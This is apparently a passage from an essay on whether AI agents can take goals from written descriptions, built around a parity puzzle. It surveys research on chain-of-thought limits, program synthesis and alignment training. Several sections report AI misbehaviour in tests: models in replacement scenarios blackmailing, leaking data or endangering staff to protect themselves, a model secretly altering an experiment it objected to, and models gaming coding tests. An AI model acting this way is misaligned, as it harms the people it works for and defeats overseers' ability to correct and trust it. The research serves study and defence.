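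They also trained a four-layer transformer on parities of 50, 75 and 90 hidden bits out of 100, so one of the cases matches the lights exactly. It reached 100 per cent accuracy whether the workings were in a fixed order or in random orders. Random orders required more training, and the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits.

### What a model can compute without writing anything down

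A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of successive operations before it produces its next token. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but does not add layers. Writing a token and reading it back adds depth because the model makes another pass through its layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to bound what a transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought, however it is trained.

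A network can count without a chain if the precision of its numbers can grow slightly with the length of the input. A suitable network of fixed depth can therefore compute U in a single pass by multiplying all 100 pairs of bits in parallel, counting the 1s, and checking whether the count is odd. With fixed precision, such a network cannot compute even the parity of a long enough input, by a classical theorem about circuits.

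Small transformers trained by He and colleagues learned to give the sum of a list of numbers modulo 60 without writing out any steps, and four layers were enough for 128 numbers. Because 60 is even, the result is odd exactly when an odd number of the inputs are odd, so these networks were in effect also computing the parity of 128 bits. However, the training supplied the correct running total at every position, so the networks did not learn from labels on the final answer alone.

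Tasks in which the order of the steps matters are harder. To find the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of rearrangements, one apparently has to follow the moves in turn. He and colleagues tested this with the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every move were always right, for up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced this written record with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. Models that never wrote anything could follow about 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The theory behind the general limit relies on a widely believed conjecture that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve such problems.

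These tasks can also serve as goals for the panel. Suppose each light that is on rearranges the cups in a particular way, and the goal is for a ball to finish under the first cup. A table of moves specifies this goal completely. But if the conjecture is true, a model of fixed depth could not reliably check the goal on a large enough panel without writing out the steps or using a tool.

A model may also fail to compute in one pass something that a suitable network could. He and colleagues posed their puzzles in words to open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without chains of thought, the models scored at most 3 per cent even on the sums modulo 60. Chains of thought helped with the rearrangements, but the largest model was still right in only 62 per cent of cases with four moves and 29 per cent with eight. An agent given the list of lights should therefore write out its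 steps, though it may still make mistakes.

A code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes, removes most of these mistakes. The model only has to write a one-line program that multiplies the list by the pattern, adds up the products and takes the remainder after division by 2, and the computer carries out the steps. The interpreter helps even more with the AES goal, in which the encrypted state of the panel must begin with a 1, because one encryption takes 160 table look-ups in the main rounds alone, plus many mixing operations, and a single mistake makes the output wrong.

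The model can still make a mistake when it copies the list into the program, and the program will then compute the wrong goal even though it runs without errors. If the program reads the list from a file instead, the model doesn't have to copy it.

### Inferring the rule from examples in context

Suppose the agent receives examples instead of a list. If it reads them in its context, the statistical query bound does not apply, because it can examine each example individually and use any method it knows.

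If the agent controls the switches and can ask for verdicts, it can identify the set in 100 tests by testing the lights one at a time. No strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 97 tests, because identifying the set takes 97 bits and each verdict provides one bit.

If the agent has only random examples, it can use Gaussian elimination. The method takes far too many steps to write out in a chain of thought, but an agent with a code interpreter can program it in a few lines.

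Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, measured how well language models infer hidden rules of this kind. They supplied 200 labelled examples, typically strings of 100 bits, for each of 13 rules. Four of the rules were parities: of all the bits, of the first 50, of 3 random bits and of 10 random bits. Another rule returned the parity of the string's SHA-256 hash.

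They compared several ways of using the examples. They trained some models on the examples by gradient descent, and gave others all 200 in a prompt and had them label new strings directly. In the method they proposed, a language model reads 100 of the examples and writes up to five short Python programs. The program that does best on the other 100 examples becomes the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on new 100-bit strings, where guessing scores about 50.

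| Method | All 100 bits | First 50 bits | 3 random bits | 10 random bits | SHA-256 parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch, best of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters | 52.2 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5-Thinking labels strings directly, no tools | 82 | 66 | 47 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-5-Thinking labels strings directly, with tools | 99 | 88 | 75 | 79 | 46 |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, no tools | 100 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
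| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 100 per cent on all four parities when writing programs with tools. Both models are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

Gradient descent failed to learn the 10-bit parity even with more data. A small network trained on 100,000 examples labelled 99.8 per cent of them correctly but only 50.7 per cent of new ones, because it had memorized the examples without finding the rule. GPT-5-Thinking, using programs and tools, found the same rule from 100 examples. It failed with ten, which is too few for any method, because ten labels provide ten bits of information and it takes 44 to identify which 10 of the 100 input bits the rule uses.

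GPT-5-Thinking succeeded when its task was to find a program, but access to a computer was not enough by itself. Singhal and colleagues also put the model, with tools, in charge of two existing systems that automate machine learning, and these scored 50.1 and 49.2 per cent on the 10-bit parity. Such systems train a predictor on the data, so they have the same weakness as gradient descent and similar methods.

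Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking wrote a correct program only for the parity of all the bits. That rule is easy to guess because it involves no hidden selection of bits, so the perfect score on it is weak evidence that the model can recover a hidden set. The random 10-bit parity is a better test, and the model needed tools for it. This is consistent with the limit of 20,000 tokens per attempt, which is far too few for Gaussian elimination without tools.

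The paper does not report whether the successful attempts used Gaussian elimination. If they did, a random set of 50 bits should be about as easy as a set of 10, because the method takes the same number of steps for both. A hundred random examples leave on average about one wrong set that also fits them all, and the other hundred would rule it out. If the models tried small sets first, they could fail on 50 random bits. The 50-bit parity in the experiment used the first half of the string, which a model might guess. The examples were fixed in advance, so the scores do not measure how well an agent would choose its own tests.

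All the methods stayed near chance on the SHA-256 rule. The labels look random to anyone who does not think of that function, and nothing in the data points to it. Yet one sentence could describe the rule, and a programmer who read it could reproduce every label with a few lines of code.

When an agent does recover the lights, it has a list of 50 numbers that it can write down, check against new panels and pass to its evaluator. It is then in the same position as an agent that received the list from a user.

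## Training a model on the text of a goal

A goal that a user states in a prompt can be lost when the session ends. To preserve it, a developer could train the model on documents that state the list of chosen lights, which would put the list into the weights. The statistical query bound does not prevent this, because the model learns to predict the list itself rather than the verdicts that follow from it.

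### Why text gives a stronger signal than labels

Suppose each document contains the words "the lights that count are", followed by the 50 numbers. A model that has never seen the list might give every number from 1 to 100 a 1 per cent chance of coming next. Training measures the model's error as −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The gradient of this error with respect to the model's score for any word is the probability the model gave that word, minus 1 if the word came next.

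If the next number is 20, the gradient is −0.99 for "20" and +0.01 for each other number, so the update makes "20" more likely in that position. If the list had contained 21 there instead, the gradient would have been −0.99 for "21". The gradient therefore depends strongly on which lights are in the set, whereas the gradient from verdicts on random patterns hardly depends on the set.

Even a learner restricted to statistical queries could recover the list from such documents. For each light, it would query how often the documents name that light as chosen. If every document gives the full list, the true answer is 0 or 1, so a tolerance of 0.4 suffices. If only one training text in a thousand gives the list, the tolerance must be below 1/2,000, which is still easy to meet. Either way, 100 queries are enough, compared with about 10²¹ when the learner sees only verdicts.

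A model that can recite the list may still be unable to use it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, separate the two abilities by giving each its own training loss. Let c be a phrase that points to a rule, such as the name of the panel, s the text of the rule, x a case and y the correct verdict. The losses are

L_text = −log p(s | c) and L_use = −log p(y | c, x).

Training on documents reduces the first loss directly. The second falls only if the model also learns to apply the rule without having it in the prompt. A model that writes a chain of thought can do this simply by writing out the list from memory and then using it exactly as it would use a list from a user.

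### Acting on text seen only in training

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether models act on descriptions seen only in training. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own behavior, and trained GPT-3 and other models on descriptions of them, for example that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt did not mention German, and the models could not use chain of thought.

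The models failed completely when trained on a single wording of each description. When trained on 300 paraphrases of each, they began to behave as described, although the training data contained no examples of the behaviour. Larger models did better. The models succeeded only partly when the prompt named a chatbot's maker instead of the chatbot, which required them to combine two facts.

GPT-3 could already answer in German, and the description only told it when to do so. Cook and colleagues tested rules that the model had to compute. They generated short Python functions with made-up names, each turning one whole number into another. In the first stage of training, Qwen3-14B saw the code of 100 functions along with worked examples of running them. In the second, it saw the code of 100 other functions without examples. It then gave the right output for the second group 37 per cent of the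 time, compared with zero before training. Either stage alone achieved little. Apparently, the model has to learn from some functions how code in its training data relates to behaviour before it can make much use of another function's code.

Once a model had completed the first stage, training it on the text of one function worked about as well as training it on up to 100 examples of the function's use. Code worked better than English descriptions, and varied phrasing was again essential. But the models were still less reliable than when the function was in the prompt.

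The comparison with 100 examples suggests that many of these functions are not hard to learn from examples, and none are known to be. The experiment therefore shows that text can replace examples, but not that a model can learn functions from text that it could not learn from examples.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 for its o-series models. The company argued that making models "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples" wasted data and left the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests poorly defined. It also argued that models failed because they had to answer immediately.

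The procedure starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The developers put the relevant part of the safety specification in the model's prompt with a user's request, and have the model reason about the rules before it replies. A second model, which can also read the rules, filters the results. The developers then delete the specification from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and replies. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that can read the rules.

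Deleting the prompt is the essential step. The rules still appear in the reasoning, so the model has to learn to supply them from memory. To apply this method to the lights, a developer would put the list in the prompt, collect transcripts in which the model copies out the list and counts the chosen lights that are on, and then delete the list from the prompts. Training on these transcripts would teach the model both to recall the list and to count the lights. If the developer kept only the final verdicts, as the earlier methods kept only the final labels, the training data would contain almost no signal about the list.

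OpenAI reported that the resulting model, o1, resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. In one transcript, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments the police cannot trace. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, reviews the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Since o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the text of the rules.

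### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the text more carefully in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. The researchers had a language model write many varied documents discussing such a spec, and trained a model on these documents after pre-training. They then trained the model on example conversations showing the desired behaviour, a stage they call alignment fine-tuning.

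Their first experiment used preferences about cheese. The examples showed an assistant with preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another to a liking for American things. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then gave both the same cheese examples. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents generalized less well.

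The cheese examples did not contain enough information to determine which value lay behind them, and the documents supplied the missing information. With the lights, information is missing only when there are few examples. Fifty labelled patterns leave about 10¹⁴ possible lists, but 120 almost always leave only one. Even then, gradient descent on large batches cannot find it. A document that states the list would solve both the lack of information and the difficulty of finding the list, but the cheese experiment tests only whether documents can supply missing information.

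Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models, reconstructing the materials that the original team had not released. They wanted to know whether documents and examples achieve more together than their separate effects would add up to. If T is the strength of the value, and the signs show whether the model received documents and examples in that order, the extra effect is

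T(+,+) − T(−,+) − T(+,−) + T(−,−).

The effect was clearly above zero in six of the twelve combinations of model and value, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model showed a strong effect for the American value and none for affordability. Three models became more pro-American when trained on the American documents without the cheese examples than with them. Each case had only one training run, so the individual results are uncertain, but together they suggest that the effect is small and depends on the model.

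### Agents under threat of replacement

Li and colleagues then tested for agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions an agent takes to protect itself or its goals. The test puts the model in charge of a company's email. Some of the emails indicate that the model may be replaced, and it has an opportunity to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a spec that explains why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, drawing in part on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples that followed the documents were single chat exchanges, with no tools or emails.

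The table gives the percentage of harmful actions in the test. It includes the figures Baines and colleagues obtained when they reran the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Examples with reasoning only | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
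| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The middle row is the deliberative-alignment baseline. It copies the stage in which the model learns from reasoning about the rules, but leaves out OpenAI's reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test the full method. Training on the documents alone or the examples alone did much worse than training on both. Training on documents and then on examples without reasoning still did better than training on examples with reasoning.

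The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed only about a fortieth as many examples to match the results of training on examples alone. For Qwen3-32B, the reduction was about sixtyfold for examples without reasoning and tenfold for examples with it. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of examples to 80,000, the Qwen3-32B trained only on examples with reasoning caught up with the version also trained on documents, and both took almost no harmful actions. A harder test might have shown a difference between them, or the documents might matter little when there is enough training on reasoning.

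The content of the spec mattered too. Models trained on five rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced the rate to 2 per cent, and adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12 per cent.

Anthropic has used a related approach for its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to reduce agentic misalignment by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a similar temptation to act harmfully. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma,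 worked equally well.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character, mixed with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail in the test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. After this training, the only examples the models received were ordinary conversations, with no special emphasis on such dilemmas. This is better evidence for training on text than the results that needed matching examples. But the stories show an AI making decisions and give its reasons, so they are partly demonstrations.

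Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers in a chat. The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. The researchers caution that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

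A good score on the blackmail test is now less informative about a model than it was when the test was new. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores zero on it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures. In one simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly altered it in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so this is not an estimate of how often it happens in real use.

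### Preferences a model had only read about

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned about preferences from documents. For the lights goal, the relevant question is whether the model then acted on preferences it had read about but never practised.

The study apparently showed that training a model on some of the traits in a description can bring out the rest of the described character. Kutasov and colleagues cite it for this finding, and they hoped for the same effect from the constitution. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) lists the study among cases where models behave unsafely because of what they learned from text elsewhere in training. In this case, the unsafe behavior was flattering users.

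So a document can fill in parts of a goal that the examples leave out. But the model in the study had practised some of the traits, and an agent with the lights goal would have nothing comparable to practise on its own panel. Examples that showed only the final state of the lights would reveal almost nothing about the list, and examples that showed the counting would reveal the list itself, so the practice would have to come from other panels.

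### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorize the constitution but ignore it. They found that models with better recall of its contents also tended to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

Baines and colleagues separated knowledge from behaviour in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. Under a charter, clerks should choose crews by skill and by how many runs each has already had, ignoring price. The alternative rule is to hire the cheapest crew. They trained the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both rules pick the same crew. When the rules later disagreed, the model followed the charter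 90 per cent of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. So the documents had determined how the model interpreted ambiguous examples, as in the cheese experiment.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the assistant picks the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it recalled the clauses and stated a preference for rules over profit about as much as before.

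In other runs, the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of written examples. A model that reasoned before it answered sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them.

Conflicting examples also weakened the results on agentic misalignment. When Baines and colleagues reconstructed the training of Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent if 2 per cent of the examples contradicted the spec. That was still well below the 65 per cent seen without the documents. With 20 per cent conflicting examples, the model acted harmfully as often as it had before any of this training.

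Rules that appear in the documents but not in the examples are the closest parallel to an undemonstrated goal. The examples used five of the charter's seven clauses, and all the models learned those five, including models that were never trained on the charter. For the other two clauses, training on the charter raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller Gemma model. Many of the documents about these two clauses included worked cases, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions.

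A second invented world was a programming language called Python 4. After training on documents about the language, GLM-4.5-Air was tested on problems that called for four rules the documents described but did not demonstrate, and it used the rules about 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it on about a thousand correct programs that did not need these rules, and its use of them fell to 50 per cent. A model trained without the documents almost never used the rules. The documents had therefore changed the model's behaviour, and examples that did not contradict them partly reversed the change.

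Two other studies found that text had even less lasting influence. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems that choose well, and another copy on ones about AI systems that choose badly. The copies differed clearly on questions similar to the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and in tests of agents after the models had been trained to reason. The documents described scenarios rather than setting out a specification, and the experiment included no safety training, so it is weak evidence about the effect of documents that state a goal outright.

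*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compares training a model on text with putting text in its prompt. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests run, often become more harmful in general. A prompt stating that cheating is acceptable during the task prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as useful to developers. The model came to defend this view, even in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more harmful than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, whereas the prompt still worked.

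They attribute this to an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour, which the documents had to overcome. When they instead used documents to link cheating with unrelated ethical opinions, later training brought out those opinions. If they are right, the lights goal is a favourable case, since no model has prior associations with a random list of 50 numbers. But the disposition to act on the list may still compete with whatever else the model has learned to do.

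### Teaching a parity goal through text

Nobody appears to have given a model a parity-like goal through text. Models can, at least in principle, learn all the goals in these experiments from examples, and often did. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) includes a parity task, but the model has to infer hidden values from labels. Each training example names four to six variables and gives the parity of their sum. The examples therefore specify which variables count but not their values, whereas the lights examples show whether each light is on but not which lights count. That parity task is also much easier than a parity of 50, because each sum has so few variables and some are repeated and cancel out.

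An experiment on the lights could follow the design of Cook and colleagues. The researchers would invent 200 named panels and draw a random list of 50 lights for each. For half of the panels, the training data would contain documents that give the list in many different wordings, and transcripts in which an assistant recalls the list, counts how many of those lights are on, and flips a switch if the number is even. The other half would have only documents, which would also state that the assistant keeps an odd number of the listed lights on. All tests would use panels from this second half.

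The first test would ask the model to recite each list, and the second would ask for verdicts on random patterns. The researchers should compare the results with those of models that receive other information about the same panels:

| Information about the test panel | Expected share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Documents that do not give the list | About 50 per cent |
| 100,000 labelled patterns, used for training in large batches | About 50 per cent |
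| The list in the prompt, with a code interpreter | Nearly 100 per cent |
| Documents that give the list | Between 50 and 100 per cent, depending on recall |

Parity is a strict test of recall. If the model misremembers each light with a probability of 1 per cent, independently on every attempt, it will get only 68 per cent of verdicts right even if it counts perfectly. At one error in 1,000 lights, it will get 95 per cent right. If it always forgets the same light, it will do no better than chance. A single forgotten light would seldom change the verdict if the goal were instead that more than half of the chosen lights be on. Testing the model on both goals with the same lists would therefore show whether a failure came from slightly faulty recall or from an inability to use the list at all.

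A model that writes out its reasoning is likely to succeed, because models can recite many texts longer than a list of 50 numbers, and a code interpreter can do the counting. Without writing out its reasoning, the model would have to recall the whole list and combine it with the pattern in one pass through its layers, which is much less likely to work.

The third test would check whether the agent acts on the goal unprompted. The researchers would give the agent control of a panel in a random state, allow it to flip at most one switch, and ask it to do another job nearby, without mentioning the goal. An agent that ignored the list would leave an odd number of chosen lights on about half the time, while one that pursued the goal would do so nearly always. The researchers could then penalize the agent for each flip, or train it further on unrelated tasks and test it again. Consistent success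 would show that the agent pursues the goal without being told to, but would not establish that it is a final goal.

They could also add a few transcripts in which the assistant leaves the number even, like the conflicting examples that Baines and colleagues used. If the transcripts show only the panels and the switches, the assistant's choices would look random to a model without the lists. A model that has learned the lists could recognize the opposite rule, so the knowledge that lets it pursue the goal might also make the goal easier to reverse.

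## How far a description relies on meanings learned from examples

One objection is that an agent given its goal in words learned those words from examples. The instruction to keep an odd number of the listed lights on means something to a language model only because training adjusted its weights until it used "odd", "listed" and "on" roughly as people do. The agent pursues whatever goal its learned evaluator derives from the text. If gradient descent cannot teach a model some concept, no description that depends on that concept will give the model the goal, so the limits on learning goals from examples also apply to learning the words that describe them.

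This is a better argument than the original objection, because it accepts that an agent can read a list and run a program. It is also correct that every description relies on learned meanings at some point. But it doesn't follow that a model can be told only goals it could have learned from labels.

### Easy words, hard sentences

To understand the lights goal, a model needs to know the names of the numbers from 1 to 100, the difference between on and off, how to count the members of a list, and the meaning of the word "odd". All of these are easy to learn from examples. Whether a written number is odd depends only on its last digit, so even a learner restricted to statistical queries could find the rule by asking how often each final digit occurs with the label. A speaker can use these hundred or so meanings to describe about 10²⁹ goals, one for each choice of 50 lights, but the statistical-query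 learner could recover only a tiny share of those goals from verdicts.

The vocabulary could be even smaller, with NAND as its only logical word. NAND joins two statements and gives "false" only when both are true. Its table has four rows, so anyone could learn it from a handful of examples. Every function of on-off inputs can be written as a combination of NANDs, so NAND and names for the lights are enough to write out the AES goal for a given key. The text would take on the order of a hundred thousand NANDs, but no word in it would be hard to learn. If the cipher is secure, no efficient learner could find the same function from its verdicts.

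In both cases, a learner cannot get the arrangement of the parts from the verdicts, but the text states it outright. This relies on what philosophers of language call compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. The effort of learning a language grows with the number of its words, while the number of things it can express grows exponentially with the length of its sentences. A language of 1,000 words has 10³⁰ strings of ten words, and if even a minute fraction of them make sense, that is far more than anyone could learn case by case. The model must still combine the parts accurately, as it does when it works through a list of lights one step at a time.

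### Words without the right concept

Composition cannot help when a model does not understand a word and nobody can explain it in terms the model does understand. Suppose a town calls some patterns on a public light panel "glim". A sealed machine announces that a pattern is glim when an odd number of 50 particular lights are on, but nobody in the town knows which 50. A model trains on years of the townspeople's writing about glim and unglim evenings. It could learn that about half of all evenings are glim and that the townspeople hold dances on them, but it could not tell whether a new pattern was glim unless it worked out the 50 lights from records of past evenings. Without knowing those lights, it would not know which patterns satisfied an instruction to keep the panel glim.

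A sealed envelope has the same effect, but an agent that cannot open it can at least detect that information is missing. The word "glim" would give the model no such sign, because it would look like any other word the model uses fluently. A wrong concept is worse still. If the model had learned that a panel is glim when more than half of its lights are on, it would carry out its task confidently and be right about half the time.

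Ordinary languages probably contain few words like "glim", whose correct use depends on the parity of 50 hidden factors. People learn most words from a limited number of cases and a little explanation, so such a word would be unlikely to survive without a definition. This makes it likely that some learner can work out the meanings of common words from examples, but a neural network won't necessarily learn the same meanings that people do.

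*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is fairly optimistic that AI systems will understand the concepts a description of their goals relies on. It argues that natural selection could not have directed human motives at inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), because people had no such concept until recently. AI systems, however, plausibly acquire concepts like honesty and harmlessness early in their development. The essay adds that understanding a concept is different from being motivated by it.

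Others are less sure that the concepts will match. The "natural abstraction" hypothesis holds that very different minds looking at the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* traces most of its author's known disagreements with Yudkowsky to this one question, and gives perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky's pessimism about it is basically correct. If Yudkowsky is right, a model might use human words convincingly while its concepts differ from ours, and descriptions would be far less reliable than they seem.

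### Whether any text fixes its own application

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised an older and more general doubt about descriptions in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked how a rule can determine what counts as following it, since any action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation. Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

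Kripke defined an operation called "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y equals x + y, and otherwise it equals 5. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit quus as well as plus. A sceptic asks what fact about this person makes 125, rather than 5, the correct answer to 68 + 57, given what they have always meant by "plus". The person might reply that adding means putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But the sceptic can then ask whether by "count" they meant counting or something that differs from it for large heaps. The same question arises about the words in every explanation.

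The same argument applies to the lights goal. Call a number "quodd" if it is odd and no greater than 40, or even and greater than 40. About three random panels in a million have more than 40 of the 50 chosen lights on, so an agent that took "odd" to mean quodd would pass almost any test on random panels. But it would do the wrong thing if a visitor switched on nearly all the lights. Adding a sentence to the instruction could rule out quodd but would leave other deviant readings open.

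Kripke's sceptic argues persuasively that no finite text determines how it should be applied. This does not help the objector, because the argument applies equally to examples. If no labelled panel has more than 40 of the chosen lights on, the labels fit "quodd" as well as "odd". And if the argument showed that an agent cannot receive a goal in words, it would also show that a human employee cannot.

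Wittgenstein replied that it must be possible to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in how people follow or break the rule. At some point, a trained person has no further explanation to give and just keeps applying the rule. Kripke developed this into the view that we are justified in saying someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with the community's often enough and others can correct them when they don't. On this view, a description conveys a goal to an agent when the agent applies the description's words as the community does.

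Many philosophers have answered more directly that an agent means by a word whatever function it is disposed to compute with it. Kripke objected that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases, whereas addition covers infinitely many. This objection has little force for a panel of lights, where the count of chosen lights can only be a whole number from 0 to 50. A user could test the agent on all 51 numbers to see whether it classifies each of them as other people do. Kripke's other objection is harder to avoid. Agents are also disposed to make mistakes, and nothing in their dispositions distinguishes mistakes from correct answers. He made the same point about machines, whose faults count as faults only relative to what their designers intended. A model that misjudges one panel in a thousand still computes some function perfectly, but people call its odd answers errors because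 they compare them with the function the user meant.

### Lights, paperclips and flourishing

Shared practice settles some goals more fully than others, depending on their wording. For the lights goal, the text and the practice of counting together settle every case, provided that a sensor reports each light as either on or off. Two competent readers could then disagree only if one of them had made a mistake.

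"Maximise paperclips" seems nearly as clear, since people rarely disagree about whether something on a desk is a paperclip. But they have never had to decide whether to count a clip too small to hold paper, a bent wire that nobody will use, or a clip that someone melts down and makes again. "Maximise" is also unclear, because it could refer to the clips that exist at one time or all the clips ever made. An agent that makes a few boxes of clips for an office will not meet these cases, but one that tries to maximise the number will seek them out, because it gets the highest total by making whatever takes the fewest resources and still counts as a paperclip. An ordinary clip weighs about a gram. If a clip that weighs a milligram also counts, the same steel makes a thousand times as many, so the agent's whole plan depends on a case that ordinary use of the word does not settle.

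A longer description would remove most of this trouble. The user could require steel clips that are between 20 and 60 millimetres long and hold ten sheets of paper, and could ask for as many as possible to exist on a certain date. People use measurements and numbers in nearly the same way, so these additions make the goal more like the example of the lights.

Adding detail to the goal "promote flourishing" helps much less. A user could explain that flourishing includes health, friendship, achievement and freedom, but people disagree about what those words cover and how to weigh them against each other. As with the "fairly bright" panel, most of the goal's content comes from what the reader has learned a word to mean.

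The objector's argument therefore applies more to flourishing than to the other goals. But the statistical query bound is no reason to think that flourishing is unlearnable, because it applies to rules like parity, where a small part of the evidence, taken alone, is no guide to the verdict. People judge whether a life is going well from signs such as health and friendship, each of which makes a favourable verdict more likely on its own. Flourishing is in this way like the goal of having more than half of the chosen lights on, which is easy to learn from labels. The greater risk is that a model learns a concept that matches people's judgments in familiar cases but not in others, just as a preference for cream cheese over Brie fitted two quite different values. Where people disagree about a case, the model has no shared practice to match.

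### Early tests on altered tasks

Whether models can understand familiar words in unfamiliar combinations is an empirical question. A model that has learned only the combinations common in its training text may respond to a description of an unusual goal by pursuing a more usual one.

In 2023 this was a serious worry. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 kinds of task, each in a standard version and in altered versions that called for the same reasoning. The altered addition task, for example, used base 9 instead of base 10, and the altered programming task used a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly more than 95 per cent of the time in base 10 but less than 20 per cent in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they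 reason, study finds*.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the altered rule by asking simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. Performance was still mostly above chance, and models that did well on a standard task tended to do well on its altered version. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

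McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, traced such failures to the fact that language models learn to predict text. GPT-4 was far better at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which is common on the internet, than one that shifts each letter by 12. Its accuracy depended on the probability of the answer as well as that of the task. It decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when they were likely sentences, but only 13 per cent when they were unlikely. In one example, it counted 30 letters in a row of 30 but also in a row of 29, apparently because 30 is the more common number in text. The same mistake would reverse the verdict on the lights goal.

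Models trained to reason before they answer narrowed the gap. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. The difference came back on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. The model also formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of a list of words, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, the rarer version.

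### Tests of current models and agents

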